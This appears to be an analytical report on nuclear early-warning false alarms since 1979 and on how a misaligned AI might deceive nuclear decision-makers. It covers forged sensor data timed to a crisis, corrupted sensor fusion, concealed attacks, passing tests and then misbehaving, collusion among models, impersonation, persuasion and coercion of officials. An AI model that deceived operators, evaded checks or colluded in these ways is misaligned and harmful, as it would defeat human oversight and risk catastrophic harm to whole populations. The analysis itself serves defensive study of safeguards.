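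The attempt to end the alarm set off more military activity. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the rules also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off when such a conference was convened. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. Engineers had added a program to catch the error, but it failed to stop the transmission. Bomber crews started their engines again and stayed on alert for 17 minutes. Brown told Carter that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system".

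NORAD then stopped using attack messages to test its lines and installed a display of its outgoing warnings. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officers were told to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. The Air Force built a separate test site, whose cost GAO put at $16 million, to keep exercises away from the live system.

### How often warnings went wrong

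Hart and Goldwater also counted the lesser alarms. Duty officers at the command posts held a missile display conference whenever they needed to discuss ambiguous data. Most of these conferences were routine and followed a natural heat source or a change in a sensor's position. Others concerned a possible threat to North America.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
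| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Two other threat assessment conferences took place besides those for the November and June alarms. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon picked up a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. Odom, who took the call at four in the morning, found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one missile's early track was consistent with a target in Alaska, Canada or Oregon. That conference ended after five minutes, when it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, as Odom reported in *Threat Assessment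 Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

GAO lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980, but this seems to be a mistake. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says the alarm did not reach that stage. Errors in computers and communications equipment, like the one in June, are harder to count. NORAD told the senators that such errors might happen two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of them before June 1980.

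The Senate figures allow a rough estimate of the chance that a threat assessment conference would occur during a crisis. The 147 possible threats in 18 months averaged almost two a week, and the four conferences about 2.7 a year. If conferences happen at random and at a constant rate, a two-week crisis would contain an average of 2.7 × 14/365, or about 0.1. The chance of at least one is then 1 − e^(−0.1), or roughly 10%. Without the March 1980 alarm, in which the missiles were real, the chance is about 7%.

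The assumptions behind this are weak. NORAD had started using a new computer system in 1979, so these may have been unusually bad months. A crisis might bring more missile tests and more nervous officers, which would raise the rate. And it is wrong to assume that a deliberate deception would come at random, because a misaligned AI could wait for a crisis.

Estimating the probability of war from the frequency of alarms is much harder, because it also requires knowing the chance that officers fail to recognise a false alarm in time and the chance that a leader then orders a launch. Four threat assessment conferences that all stopped short of the president provide little evidence about either. Even if each had had a 50% chance of going further, there would still have been a 1 in 16 chance that all four stopped. Any precise figure for the yearly risk of accidental nuclear war therefore depends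 mainly on someone's judgement about how officers and leaders would act.

### Whether the safeguards worked

Hart and Goldwater were confident that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. They thought the system as a whole had worked because people recognised that the machines' information was false. They considered starting the bombers' engines a sensible precaution, since bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape an attack and a nuclear strike would require many further decisions. Brown had reached a similar conclusion about the 1979 false alarm, telling Carter that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy uses the senators' findings to answer critics who say that land-based missiles are on a hair trigger.

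GAO was more concerned, and its 1981 report said that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". In 1985, an official testifying for GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote in a 1979 State Department memo that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

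*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* summarises the most developed pessimistic argument, which comes from Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford. He treats the alarms as "normal accidents", failures that complex systems will eventually produce however hard people try to prevent them. He thinks officials might have launched the bombers or done something worse if the Soviets had been testing a missile at the same moment, or if there had been serious tension with Moscow. Sagan also thinks military organisations are bad at learning from such events. They blame a cheap chip or a careless employee, and convince themselves that the design is foolproof.

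The events between November 1979 and June 1980 partly support him. Brown told Carter in November that the warning system was fundamentally sound, but within seven months he called its computer problems very serious. The fix for the June fault failed when it was first tested. But the armed forces did learn something. They launched fighters in November but not in June, and later in June the Joint Chiefs of Staff directed commanders not to move forces on computer-generated warnings without confirmation, according to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive.

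The optimists are probably right that none of the American alarms came close to a launch, but those alarms were in some respects easy to dismiss. In June 1980 the reported numbers of missiles were absurd, and in 1960 the "missiles" had no apparent launch site or target. The American alarms in the table also came when there was no direct confrontation between Washington and Moscow. The Soviet alarm of 1983 came at one of the worst points in Cold War relations, three weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

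In a crisis, each side also watches the other's reaction to an alarm. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists later asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond to it. A US defense official could only say he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

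The evidence is also incomplete. Some false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 remained almost unknown for many years. A six-second alarm on 28 May 1980, from the same chip that failed in June, did not become public until 2012. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without causing alerts. The public knows of only scattered cases in Russia and China, and nothing suggests that there were no others.

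The historical record also has a survivorship problem, because if a false alarm had led to an all-out nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. The absence of such a case is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The problem is smaller for near misses, which people survive and can record. If alarms often reached presidents and came within a minute of a launch order, there should be more known cases like Yeltsin's in 1995, unless governments have kept them secret. So the record gives some reason to think that people usually catch accidental errors early, but much less reason to think that they would catch errors designed to be believed.

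### Why the 1979 alarm is closest to deliberate deception

The data that reached NORAD's screens in November 1979 are a better model of how a misaligned AI might corrupt warnings than a chip that inserts random 2s, because people had written the data to look like a Soviet attack. The data had the signature of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, according to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015). They also appeared at several command posts at once, so the warning did not look like a local fault.

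Two of the three clues that showed the June 1980 alarm was false were therefore weak or missing in November 1979. The apparent attack was plausible, and the command posts saw much the same picture, whereas in June 1980 they disagreed. Petrov's reasoning would not have helped either, because the apparent attack was large enough to be a real first strike. Officers mainly had to rely on the sensors, which were working and had detected nothing.

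They could do so only because of how engineers had arranged the network. Data from the satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars went directly to all four main command posts. Data from the other sensors, including the Thule radar, went only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis, so anyone outside NORAD had to trust its computers for those sensors. A modern system that merges hundreds of sources in one program could recreate this weakness on a larger scale, unless commanders can still see the original sensor data by a separate route. It is less clear whether a deceiver could corrupt both routes at once.

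The exercise data was also limited in ways that an AI's interference might not be. It was on the live system for about three minutes, on an ordinary day rather than at the height of a crisis, and the simulation could not react when officers began to doubt it. Even so, NORAD's staff could not immediately tell the exercise from a real attack, and two kinds of aircraft took off in response.

A misaligned AI could do damage even with a false attack less convincing than this one. After the June alarms, Brown worried that repeated false warnings might lead officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether command posts that had coped well with stray data could have dealt with a real attack that followed it. Officers who learn to distrust their screens are harder to fool with a false attack, but a rival that notices their distrust may conclude that a surprise attack would succeed.

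## Deliberately false warning and the check of one sensor against another

The chip that failed in June 1980 failed at random and produced numbers that made no sense. An AI that set out to create a false warning could wait for a crisis, when officers half expect an attack, and invent one of believable size and origin. It could also make the false data match across command posts to avoid the kind of mismatch that exposed the faulty chip.

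Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled the risk that the United States or Russia would mistake a false alarm for an attack, using Poisson processes, which describe events that happen at random around an average rate. This is a reasonable way to model false alarms caused by faulty chips or reflected sunlight, but not those caused deliberately.

A deceiver also risks being discovered. Turner pointed out in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures* (1969) that deliberate interference with warning sensors can itself be a sign that an attack is coming. Turner wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, and was thinking of human enemies. If an AI tampered with the sensors for reasons of its own, officers who found the tampering would probably blame a rival state, and in a crisis that mistake could be as dangerous as the false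 warning.

### Where warning data can go wrong

The most detailed public description of how American officers check missile warnings is a Strategic Command instruction from 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a research group that studies nuclear risks, obtained a censored copy in 2018, and its director, Peter Hayes (not the Hays who described the launch procedure), explains it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026). According to the instruction, designers can adjust how often a warning system makes mistakes, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". That problem remains, though some of the procedures may have changed since 2011.

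The aurora, sunlight or a harmless rocket can trigger a false warning at a sensor. Operators can check the warning by observing the same event in another way. For regional warning, Strategic Command gives its satellites the top rating over an area only if two of them can see all of it from different angles. The second angle helps to locate a rocket plume and rule out a reflection. A deceiver would have to put something in front of the sensors or blind them to cause a false reading at the sensors themselves. An AI with no rockets or transmitters would probably find it easier to change the data later, inside a computer.

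Data can also change on the way to the command centre. The American system sends each message by a fast route and by a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and software deletes the duplicate when both copies arrive. Sending two copies makes a warning less likely to get lost, but it doesn't test whether the warning is true, because both copies come from the same source.

Officers can test a warning by calling the crew at the sensor. Hayes describes the "voice tell" procedure, in which sensor crews read out their data in a set format if the data lines or the computers at Cheyenne Mountain stop working. A deceiver would want to keep the lines working, so officers would need to call even when nothing seemed broken. The call would help only if the crew could see the radar's own returns, rather than a copy of what was on the officers' screens, and if the voice on the line was really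 a crew member's.

Voice contact may also be harder to maintain during a real attack. In a regional missile attack, the unit that first detects a launch opens a conference call, and the missile warning centre tells everyone on the call which reports are false. Under the instruction, staff should expect no response from some users, "particularly during real world events".

The next stage is fusion, in which software works out which detections come from the same event. Turner calculated the effect of a mistake at this stage on a hypothetical system that warns of an attack when it counts 11 launches within five minutes. The system makes about 20 false detections an hour. If they occur independently, 11 of them will fall within five minutes about twice a year. If every natural disturbance instead shows up on two sensors, and the software fails to recognise that both have detected the same thing,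 the system counts each disturbance as two launches. The total number of false detections stays the same, but they now come in pairs, and the false warnings rise to 149 a year. If they come in threes, there are more than 1,000 false warnings a year.

The last stage is what operators see and pass on. In peacetime, an operator at a regional warning unit must take two separate actions to release a missile report, but the site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis. The rule prevents accidental releases, but an operator could still release a false report that looks genuine on the screen. A better protection worked in 1979, when officers could compare NORAD's display with data straight from the sensors.

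### How much two sensors prove

Dual phenomenology, the rule that satellites and radars must both report an attack, works because the two kinds of sensor rely on different physics. Sunlight on clouds may look like a launch to a satellite, but a radar won't find a missile there. The moon triggered a false alarm on a radar in 1960, but it doesn't look like a rocket plume to a satellite. RAND explains that the rule lets operators screen out false alarms that affect only one system.

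The rule has limits even when nobody fakes a warning. It cannot show that a real rocket is harmless, because both kinds of sensor would correctly detect it. It also works less well against bombers and cruise missiles. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, note that these give off far less heat than ballistic missiles, which makes it hard for satellites to confirm what radars detect. Coverage can also be incomplete. Under the American instruction, a sensor system gets the top rating if it covers at least 75% of the area from which a threat might come.

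Bayes's rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what the second sensor adds. It starts from the prior, which is the probability of an attack before any sensor has signalled. If *p* is the prior and *f* is the chance that the same signals would appear without an attack, then:

probability of a real attack = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that each sensor always detects a real attack, but has a 1 in 100 chance of giving a false signal when there isn't one. In peacetime, the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 100,000. Out of 100,000 peacetime occasions, there will be one real attack and about 1,000 false signals from the first sensor. An officer who sees one signal should therefore think the probability of an attack is only about 0.1%. If the sensors are independent, both will give false signals on about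 10 of the 100,000 occasions. An officer who sees two signals should therefore think the probability of an attack is about 9%, because there is one real attack for every 10 false alarms.

In a severe crisis, the prior probability of an attack might be 1 in 100. Out of 100,000 occasions, there would now be 1,000 real attacks but still only about 10 occasions on which both sensors were wrong, so if both reported an attack, it would be 99% likely to be real.

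Now suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that something has corrupted both sensors together. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or one deceiver makes several supposedly independent checks fail at once. It would produce about 1,000 false double signals, roughly as many as the real attacks, so the probability of an attack when both sensors signal one would fall to about 50%.

| Prior chance of attack | Signals | Chance that both sensors are corrupted together | Probability of a real attack |
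|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | One | Not applicable | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Two | None | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | One | Not applicable | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | Two | None | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | Two | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | Two | 1 in 100 | 50% |

With a 1 in 100 chance of joint corruption, two signals are no stronger evidence of an attack than one. An officer who assumed that the sensors were independent would be 99% sure that an attack was real when the probability was only about 50%. Better sensors would hardly help, because joint corruption would cause nearly all the false double signals. Even if engineers cut each sensor's false signals to 1 in 1,000, the probability of a real attack would still be about 50%.

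A third check would help much more if the deceiver could not reach it. Suppose an officer phones a radar crew that has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly confirming an attack. If that error is independent of whatever corrupted the sensors, a confirmation brings the probability of a real attack back up to 99%.

The chance of joint corruption is the hardest number to estimate. Nobody can work it out from past accidents, because a deceiver's behaviour depends on its aims and how much access it has. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* makes the more general point that analysts have so little evidence that their probabilities "may be fuzzy". The prior is uncertain too, and a deceiver might be able to raise it by making the crisis worse. Officers don't use this formula to decide whether to recommend a launch, and a president would have to weigh the consequences as well as the odds.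 But the example shows that in a crisis, a small chance of joint corruption matters more than the accuracy of either sensor.

### Attacks that a deceiver hides

A deceiver could also conceal a real attack. A misaligned AI might do this for a human partner, such as the government in Shulman's scenario that strikes first with an AI's help. It might also persuade leaders that their warning system could miss an attack, giving them a reason to launch on weaker evidence next time. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. They report that an adversary could use false information to prompt mistaken retaliation or to make a president doubt reports of a real attack.

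Measures that reduce false warnings can make an attack easier to hide. In Turner's hypothetical system, each sensor network detects 70% of launches, and a threshold of 11 detections gives a 95% chance of noticing an attack by 20 missiles. An enemy could launch up to 10 missiles without reaching that threshold. If engineers improved detection to 99%, they might be tempted to raise the threshold to 19, since a 20-missile attack would still reach it and false detections almost never would. But then an enemy could fire 18 missiles without setting off a warning. Turner therefore recommended the lowest threshold that keeps false warnings tolerable.

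A lack of signals can be evidence, although people may misread it. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) applies a Bayesian model to the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor and finds that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was highly informative, but that analysts misinterpreted it. Modern warning units must, according to Hayes, report at once if a fault will last more than two minutes, so a sensor that went dead would attract attention. A sensor that seemed to be working normally but had stopped showing certain missiles would be much harder to notice.

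Suppose now that each sensor in the crisis example misses 5% of real attacks. If one sensor signals an attack and the other is silent, the probability of an attack is about 5%. If the officers think a deceiver would have a 50% chance of silencing the second sensor during a real attack, the probability rises to about a third.

American officers dismissed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 largely because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. If they had suspected that someone might be hiding missiles from those sensors, they would have been less reassured. Officers who guard against hidden attacks are therefore easier to deceive with a false warning.

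### What AI does to the independence of the sensors

The same AI software may process data from both a satellite and a radar. If it gives officers only one combined assessment, a fault in that software has the same effect as corrupting both sensors at once, even though the sensors themselves still rely on different physics.

Richter and Tom found much interest in such combined verdicts among Chinese military researchers. Some of the research they describe uses machine learning to merge measurements from several sensors and decide whether an object is a ballistic missile. This can make detection faster and keep the system working if one sensor fails. But operators may no longer be able to trace the result to a particular sensor. With minutes to decide, they may rely on a confident verdict from the software instead of waiting for two separate systems to agree. Richter and Tom also cite an analysis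 of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missed attacks.

They conclude that China probably lacks a dual phenomenology requirement. This may be right, but their evidence comes mainly from journals and textbooks, which are unlikely to reveal the rules for nuclear use. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot be highly confident. They would change their minds if they learned, for example, that China assesses each type of sensor separately or treats the combined verdict only as advice. Any nuclear state could adopt both practices as safeguards.

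American proposals go beyond merging sensor data. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a former Pentagon official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests that AI could combine infrared and radar data with records of past launches and quickly add intelligence about an enemy's readiness and patrols. This might speed up the assessment, but it would mix the prior probability of an attack with the sensor evidence, which Bayes's rule keeps separate. Intelligence that an enemy has put its forces on alert belongs in the prior. If the software has already used it to raise the probability of an attack, and officers raise the probability again because they have read the same report, they will count that report twice.

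Newer software is also harder to inspect. Mishra and Reiner observe that nuclear planners have traditionally preferred systems whose reasoning people can follow and verify. Rule-based programs always give the same output for the same input, and an engineer can look up the rule. Deep learning, which passes data through many layers of calculation, is better at recognising complex patterns, but it rarely gives a reason that an officer can examine. Officers would have found the June 1980 alarm harder to dismiss if the screen had shown only a high probability of attack.

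An attacker can also fool pattern-recognition software deliberately. Since 2013, researchers have repeatedly shown that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice can make software misidentify what is in it with high confidence. They call such altered images adversarial examples. An image that fools one program often fools others trained separately for the same task, so two programs can have the same weakness even if different companies built them.

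Most of these experiments used ordinary photographs, so the results may not carry over to missile warning. Altering a real scene viewed by a satellite is much harder than editing a digital image. No comparable test of nuclear warning software seems to be public, so nobody outside government can say how vulnerable it is. A misaligned AI that already ran the fusion software wouldn't need adversarial examples, because it could produce a false result directly.

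Training data are another possible common cause. There has never been a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train warning software partly on simulated ones, as Shaw and colleagues point out. If developers trained several programs on the same simulations, the programs might all mistake a forgery that matched those simulations for a real attack, or all miss a real attack that didn't match them.

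### Whether AI could make warnings more trustworthy

Supporters of AI in early warning can reply that the existing system also makes mistakes. Long accepts that AI could cause a false alarm, but thinks the risk is "likely modest" compared with today's partly automated process. Many of the experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed expected more sensors and better data fusion to reduce false warnings. If they are right, commanders would also have more reason to trust a warning they still received.

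AI might be particularly good at exposing forgeries. Turner described how a system could use a missile's early track to predict what another sensor should detect later in its flight. If the later observation matched, the system could treat the event as verified. If it matched only partly, or never came, officers would have reason to doubt the warning. A modern program could make such comparisons for hundreds of missiles at once, and a forger would have to make every one match. A program with access to old exercises might also have recognised within seconds that the attack on NORAD's screens in November 1979 was a simulation.

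Shaw and colleagues also suggest a "multi-model rule", under which several different AI models vote on whether a warning is real. If three independent models are each wrong 1% of the time, a majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Voting therefore works well against random errors, but it does little against a weakness that all the models share, and misaligned models that cooperated could outvote an honest one. They also propose cryptographic records of a model's training data, which could show that nobody had altered the data afterwards, but not that the data were realistic to begin with.

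Edward Geist, who co-wrote RAND's 2018 paper on AI and nuclear war, is more pessimistic. According to Shaw and colleagues, he thinks it will become easier to insert false data into an enemy's systems than to detect it. Whether he is right may depend as much on how engineers build warning networks as on how capable AI becomes. Forging a warning is much harder if the satellites and radars have separate computers, displays and crews than if all their data passes through one program.

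Long is probably right about accidental false alarms, especially if the AI works alongside the existing checks. But he compares AI with today's system and gives no estimate for a system that deliberately deceives its operators. Fewer accidental alarms could make deception easier, because officers who had not seen a false warning for years might stop calling the radar crews.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing nuclear-related AI for false alarms and deliberate manipulation, and testing how well people and software perform together under realistic conditions. Such tests could reveal many faults in an ordinary program, but they would be less reliable for an advanced AI that could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Officers would therefore still need a way to check the sensors without going through the AI.

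## Deceiving leaders with forged evidence, impersonation and persuasion

A misaligned AI with no access to warning systems could still reach a leader through the news, by telephone or in conversation. Its forgeries might even affect how officials judge a missile warning. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations explains in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that American officials don't rely only on satellites to verify an attack. They may also check foreign leaders' recent statements and search social media and foreign news for reports from the ground. Any of these could include deepfakes, which are videos, images or recordings convincingly altered or invented, usually with AI.

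An AI outside the government has four main ways to influence a leader, and each works only if a particular person believes a particular thing for long enough.

| Route | What the target must believe | Who must believe it | For how long | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged media | An attack, or preparation for one, is real | Analysts and advisers, or the leader directly | Minutes during a missile warning, otherwise hours or days | Comparison with the government's own sensors and forces |
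| Impersonation | A threat or promise comes from a foreign counterpart | The leader, and the aide who puts the call through | Until someone reaches the real person | Calling back on a number already on file |
| Tailored persuasion | A rival intends to attack, or waiting is too dangerous | The leader or a trusted adviser | Months, up to the moment of decision | Advisers who rely on other sources |
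| Coercion | A threat is real, and obeying will end it | One official with useful access | As long as the AI needs help | A colleague with the same duties, and a safe way to report threats |

### Forged pictures and news stories

In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded publicly to a fabricated nuclear threat. A website called AWD News had published a headline saying that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan if it sent troops to Syria. Asif wrote on Twitter that Israel was forgetting that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The article's first paragraph contradicted its headline by attributing the threat to a former minister, Moshe Ya'alon, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn pointed out. Israel's defence ministry replied the next day that Ya'alon had never said it, and Asif deleted his message. The day's delay did no harm at a quiet time, but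 NTI's *Fake News, Real Consequences* raises the worry that a minister could make the same mistake during a diplomatic crisis.

The forged surrender video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had a much more ambitious aim and failed quickly. To succeed, it had to convince large numbers of soldiers for long enough that they stopped fighting. On 16 March 2022, hackers put a false surrender message into the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), and a video of Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms spread the same day. Zelensky promptly filmed a reply. Ukraine had also tried to prepare the public for such fakes, a strategy that an expert quoted by Euronews (2022) thought politicians elsewhere could copy. The video also failed partly because it was poorly made. Fortune (2022) describes Zelensky's head "planted crudely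 on a pale, motionless body", and quotes a researcher who warned that later fakes might be better made.

Later fakes got further. On the night of 7 May 2025, as India began a military operation against Pakistan, a deepfake appeared of a Pakistani general, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two aircraft. Bellingcat's *India-Pakistan Conflict* (2025) counted nearly 700,000 shares on X within two days and found that several Indian news organisations, including the large broadcaster NDTV, had run the story. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, then told his country's Senate that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called the Pakistani air force the "undisputed king of the skies". The newspaper had published no such article, and the page he cited was probably AI-generated, according to Geo News' *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force*. Both fakes contained good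 news for the people who repeated them, which may be why the journalists and Dar didn't check.

Forgeries were even more common in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. The Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper, posted a satellite image that supposedly showed a wrecked American radar in Qatar. Taipei Times (2026) reported that it was an AI-altered picture of a base in Bahrain. According to Coast FM's *Trump fooled by fake AI video*, President Donald Trump saw footage of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln in flames and asked his generals about it, and they told him it was fake.

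This is the clearest case of a forgery reaching a leader with the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and a single question exposed it. The question was easy to answer because the US military knows where its own ships are and whether they are on fire. If the footage had shown Chinese missile launchers leaving their garrisons, the generals would have needed satellite images or other intelligence to check it, which could have taken hours.

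Exposing a forgery doesn't always reveal what happened. An AI-made picture of damage to an American naval base in Bahrain was close to the truth, according to an analyst cited in The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026). Leaders may also dismiss true reports as fake. According to Republic World's *Trump Accuses Iran of Using AI to Spread Fake Wartime Propaganda* (2026), Trump did this with some reports of Iranian attacks by boats packed with explosives, although Reuters had confirmed footage of such an attack. A deceiver could encourage such dismissals by flooding the news with obvious fakes, so that a leader ignores a real warning.

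Leaders may also knowingly use false evidence. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarises Polina Sinovets's argument about October 2022, when Russia was preparing to withdraw 20,000 to 30,000 troops from southern Kherson. She thinks Vladimir Putin spread false claims, partly through deepfakes, that Ukraine would detonate a "dirty bomb", to justify in advance his own possible use of a tactical nuclear weapon. An AI that supplied such a pretext would not have to fool the leader, so checks that protect leaders from deception would not stop it.

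### A false foreign minister on the telephone

An ordinary telephone call did more to move armed forces than any of these forgeries. Late on 28 November 2008, two days after gunmen began attacking Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, called President Asif Ali Zardari of Pakistan. He ignored Zardari's conciliatory replies and threatened military action. Dawn reported that presidential staff had put the call through without verifying it because of the tension over the attacks.

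Pakistan's air force went on its highest alert and flew patrols with live ammunition. Security officials talked of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, called the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night, and he denied making any threat. For about 24 hours, two nuclear powers were preparing for war because of a hoax, though none of these accounts mentions a change in Pakistan's nuclear forces.

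The same caller had less success with other offices. American checks kept him from reaching Rice. A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* cited investigators who identified him as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant with a smuggled mobile phone in a Pakistani jail. They said he had also called Mukherjee's office posing as Zardari. The operators there began to verify his identity. Pakistan's standard procedure would probably have exposed him too, because it required staff to write down the number and message, consult the foreign ministry and the Indian high commission, and call back.

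Pakistan's information minister insisted to reporters that staff had verified and cross-checked the call, as Dawn also reported. She was probably relying in part on a Delhi number that Pakistani officials had traced. The investigators said this number belonged to Indian officials who were checking on Sheikh's earlier call. If the investigators were right, India's attempt at verification looked to Pakistani officials like proof that the threat was genuine.

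Asking the supposed sender can also produce a wrong answer. According to leaked American cables described in The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, an Indian official told US diplomats on 1 December that Mukherjee had made the call. India's national security adviser contradicted her the same day, and she corrected herself two days later. The American ambassador suspected the official had seen notes for a possible conversation and assumed it had taken place.

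Sheikh didn't need a good imitation, because Mukherjee had apparently never spoken to Zardari by telephone. AI would help most where leaders know each other's voices. Baig's *Deepfakes, nuclear weapons* reports that someone has already imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to seek information from his counterparts. Calling back on a known number would expose even a perfect imitation, unless the AI also controlled the line or the staff skipped the check, as they did in 2008.

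### What the persuasion experiments measured

An AI could also persuade people without forging evidence. For example, it could correspond with an adviser for months under a false identity, perhaps as a journalist or a fellow expert, and gradually convince them that a rival was planning a first strike. The best evidence on how persuasive AI can be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

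In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured persuasion as the shift in opinion compared with that group.

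| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still lost.

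The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

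The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased average donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations. An AI trying to influence a decision a year away would therefore have to keep talking to its target or wait until shortly before the decision. Nobody has shown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

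These results are weak evidence of how officials would respond in a crisis. The participants were paid volunteers with no responsibility for the policies they discussed, and giving away a pound is very different from ordering a nuclear strike. An official has colleagues who will argue back, may know the subject far better than the AI's usual audience, and is unlikely to spend 15 minutes exchanging messages with a stranger when missiles may be on their way. Knowledge gave only a little protection in the experiments. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

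Some of these differences favour the AI. The experiments involved strangers, while an AI could spend months earning an adviser's trust. Staff can check claims, but the unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and checking them all at ten minutes each would take more than six hours.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to follow an AI's advice blindly. This seems right when an AI openly recommends a nuclear strike. The argument is less reassuring when an AI has already helped form the leader's judgement, especially if the leader never knew an AI was involved.

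### Coercion

Coercion is the least documented of the four routes. An AI might threaten to reveal an official's secret or harm their family, or it might invent compromising material. Threatening a president would probably achieve little, because starting a nuclear war would be worse than having almost any personal secret exposed. A duty officer or an aide is a more plausible target, because the AI could ask them for something that seemed minor, such as putting through an unverified call or removing a caveat from a report.

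The official would have to believe the threat and keep quiet about it. A second person who handles the same calls or reports could notice the change. An official who can report blackmail without losing their job also has less reason to obey. Deepfakes may weaken this kind of blackmail, since a victim can more plausibly claim that the material is fake, but coercion over something true would be harder to resist.

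### Whether a deepfake could lead to nuclear use

Dumbacher starts from the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike and the few minutes that launch on warning allows for the decision. Trump also sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. She fears that a leader who had just watched one might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese exercise for an assault on American allies. Even if the leader believed this for only a few minutes, that could be long enough to order a strike.

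The weak point in this scenario is the step from a leader's false belief to a launch. Dumbacher mentions the Zelensky video and a 2023 deepfake in which Putin announced a full mobilisation, but doesn't claim that either affected nuclear forces. In a decision about whether to retaliate, a fake video would mainly affect how likely leaders already thought an attack was, since it can't make missiles appear on radar.

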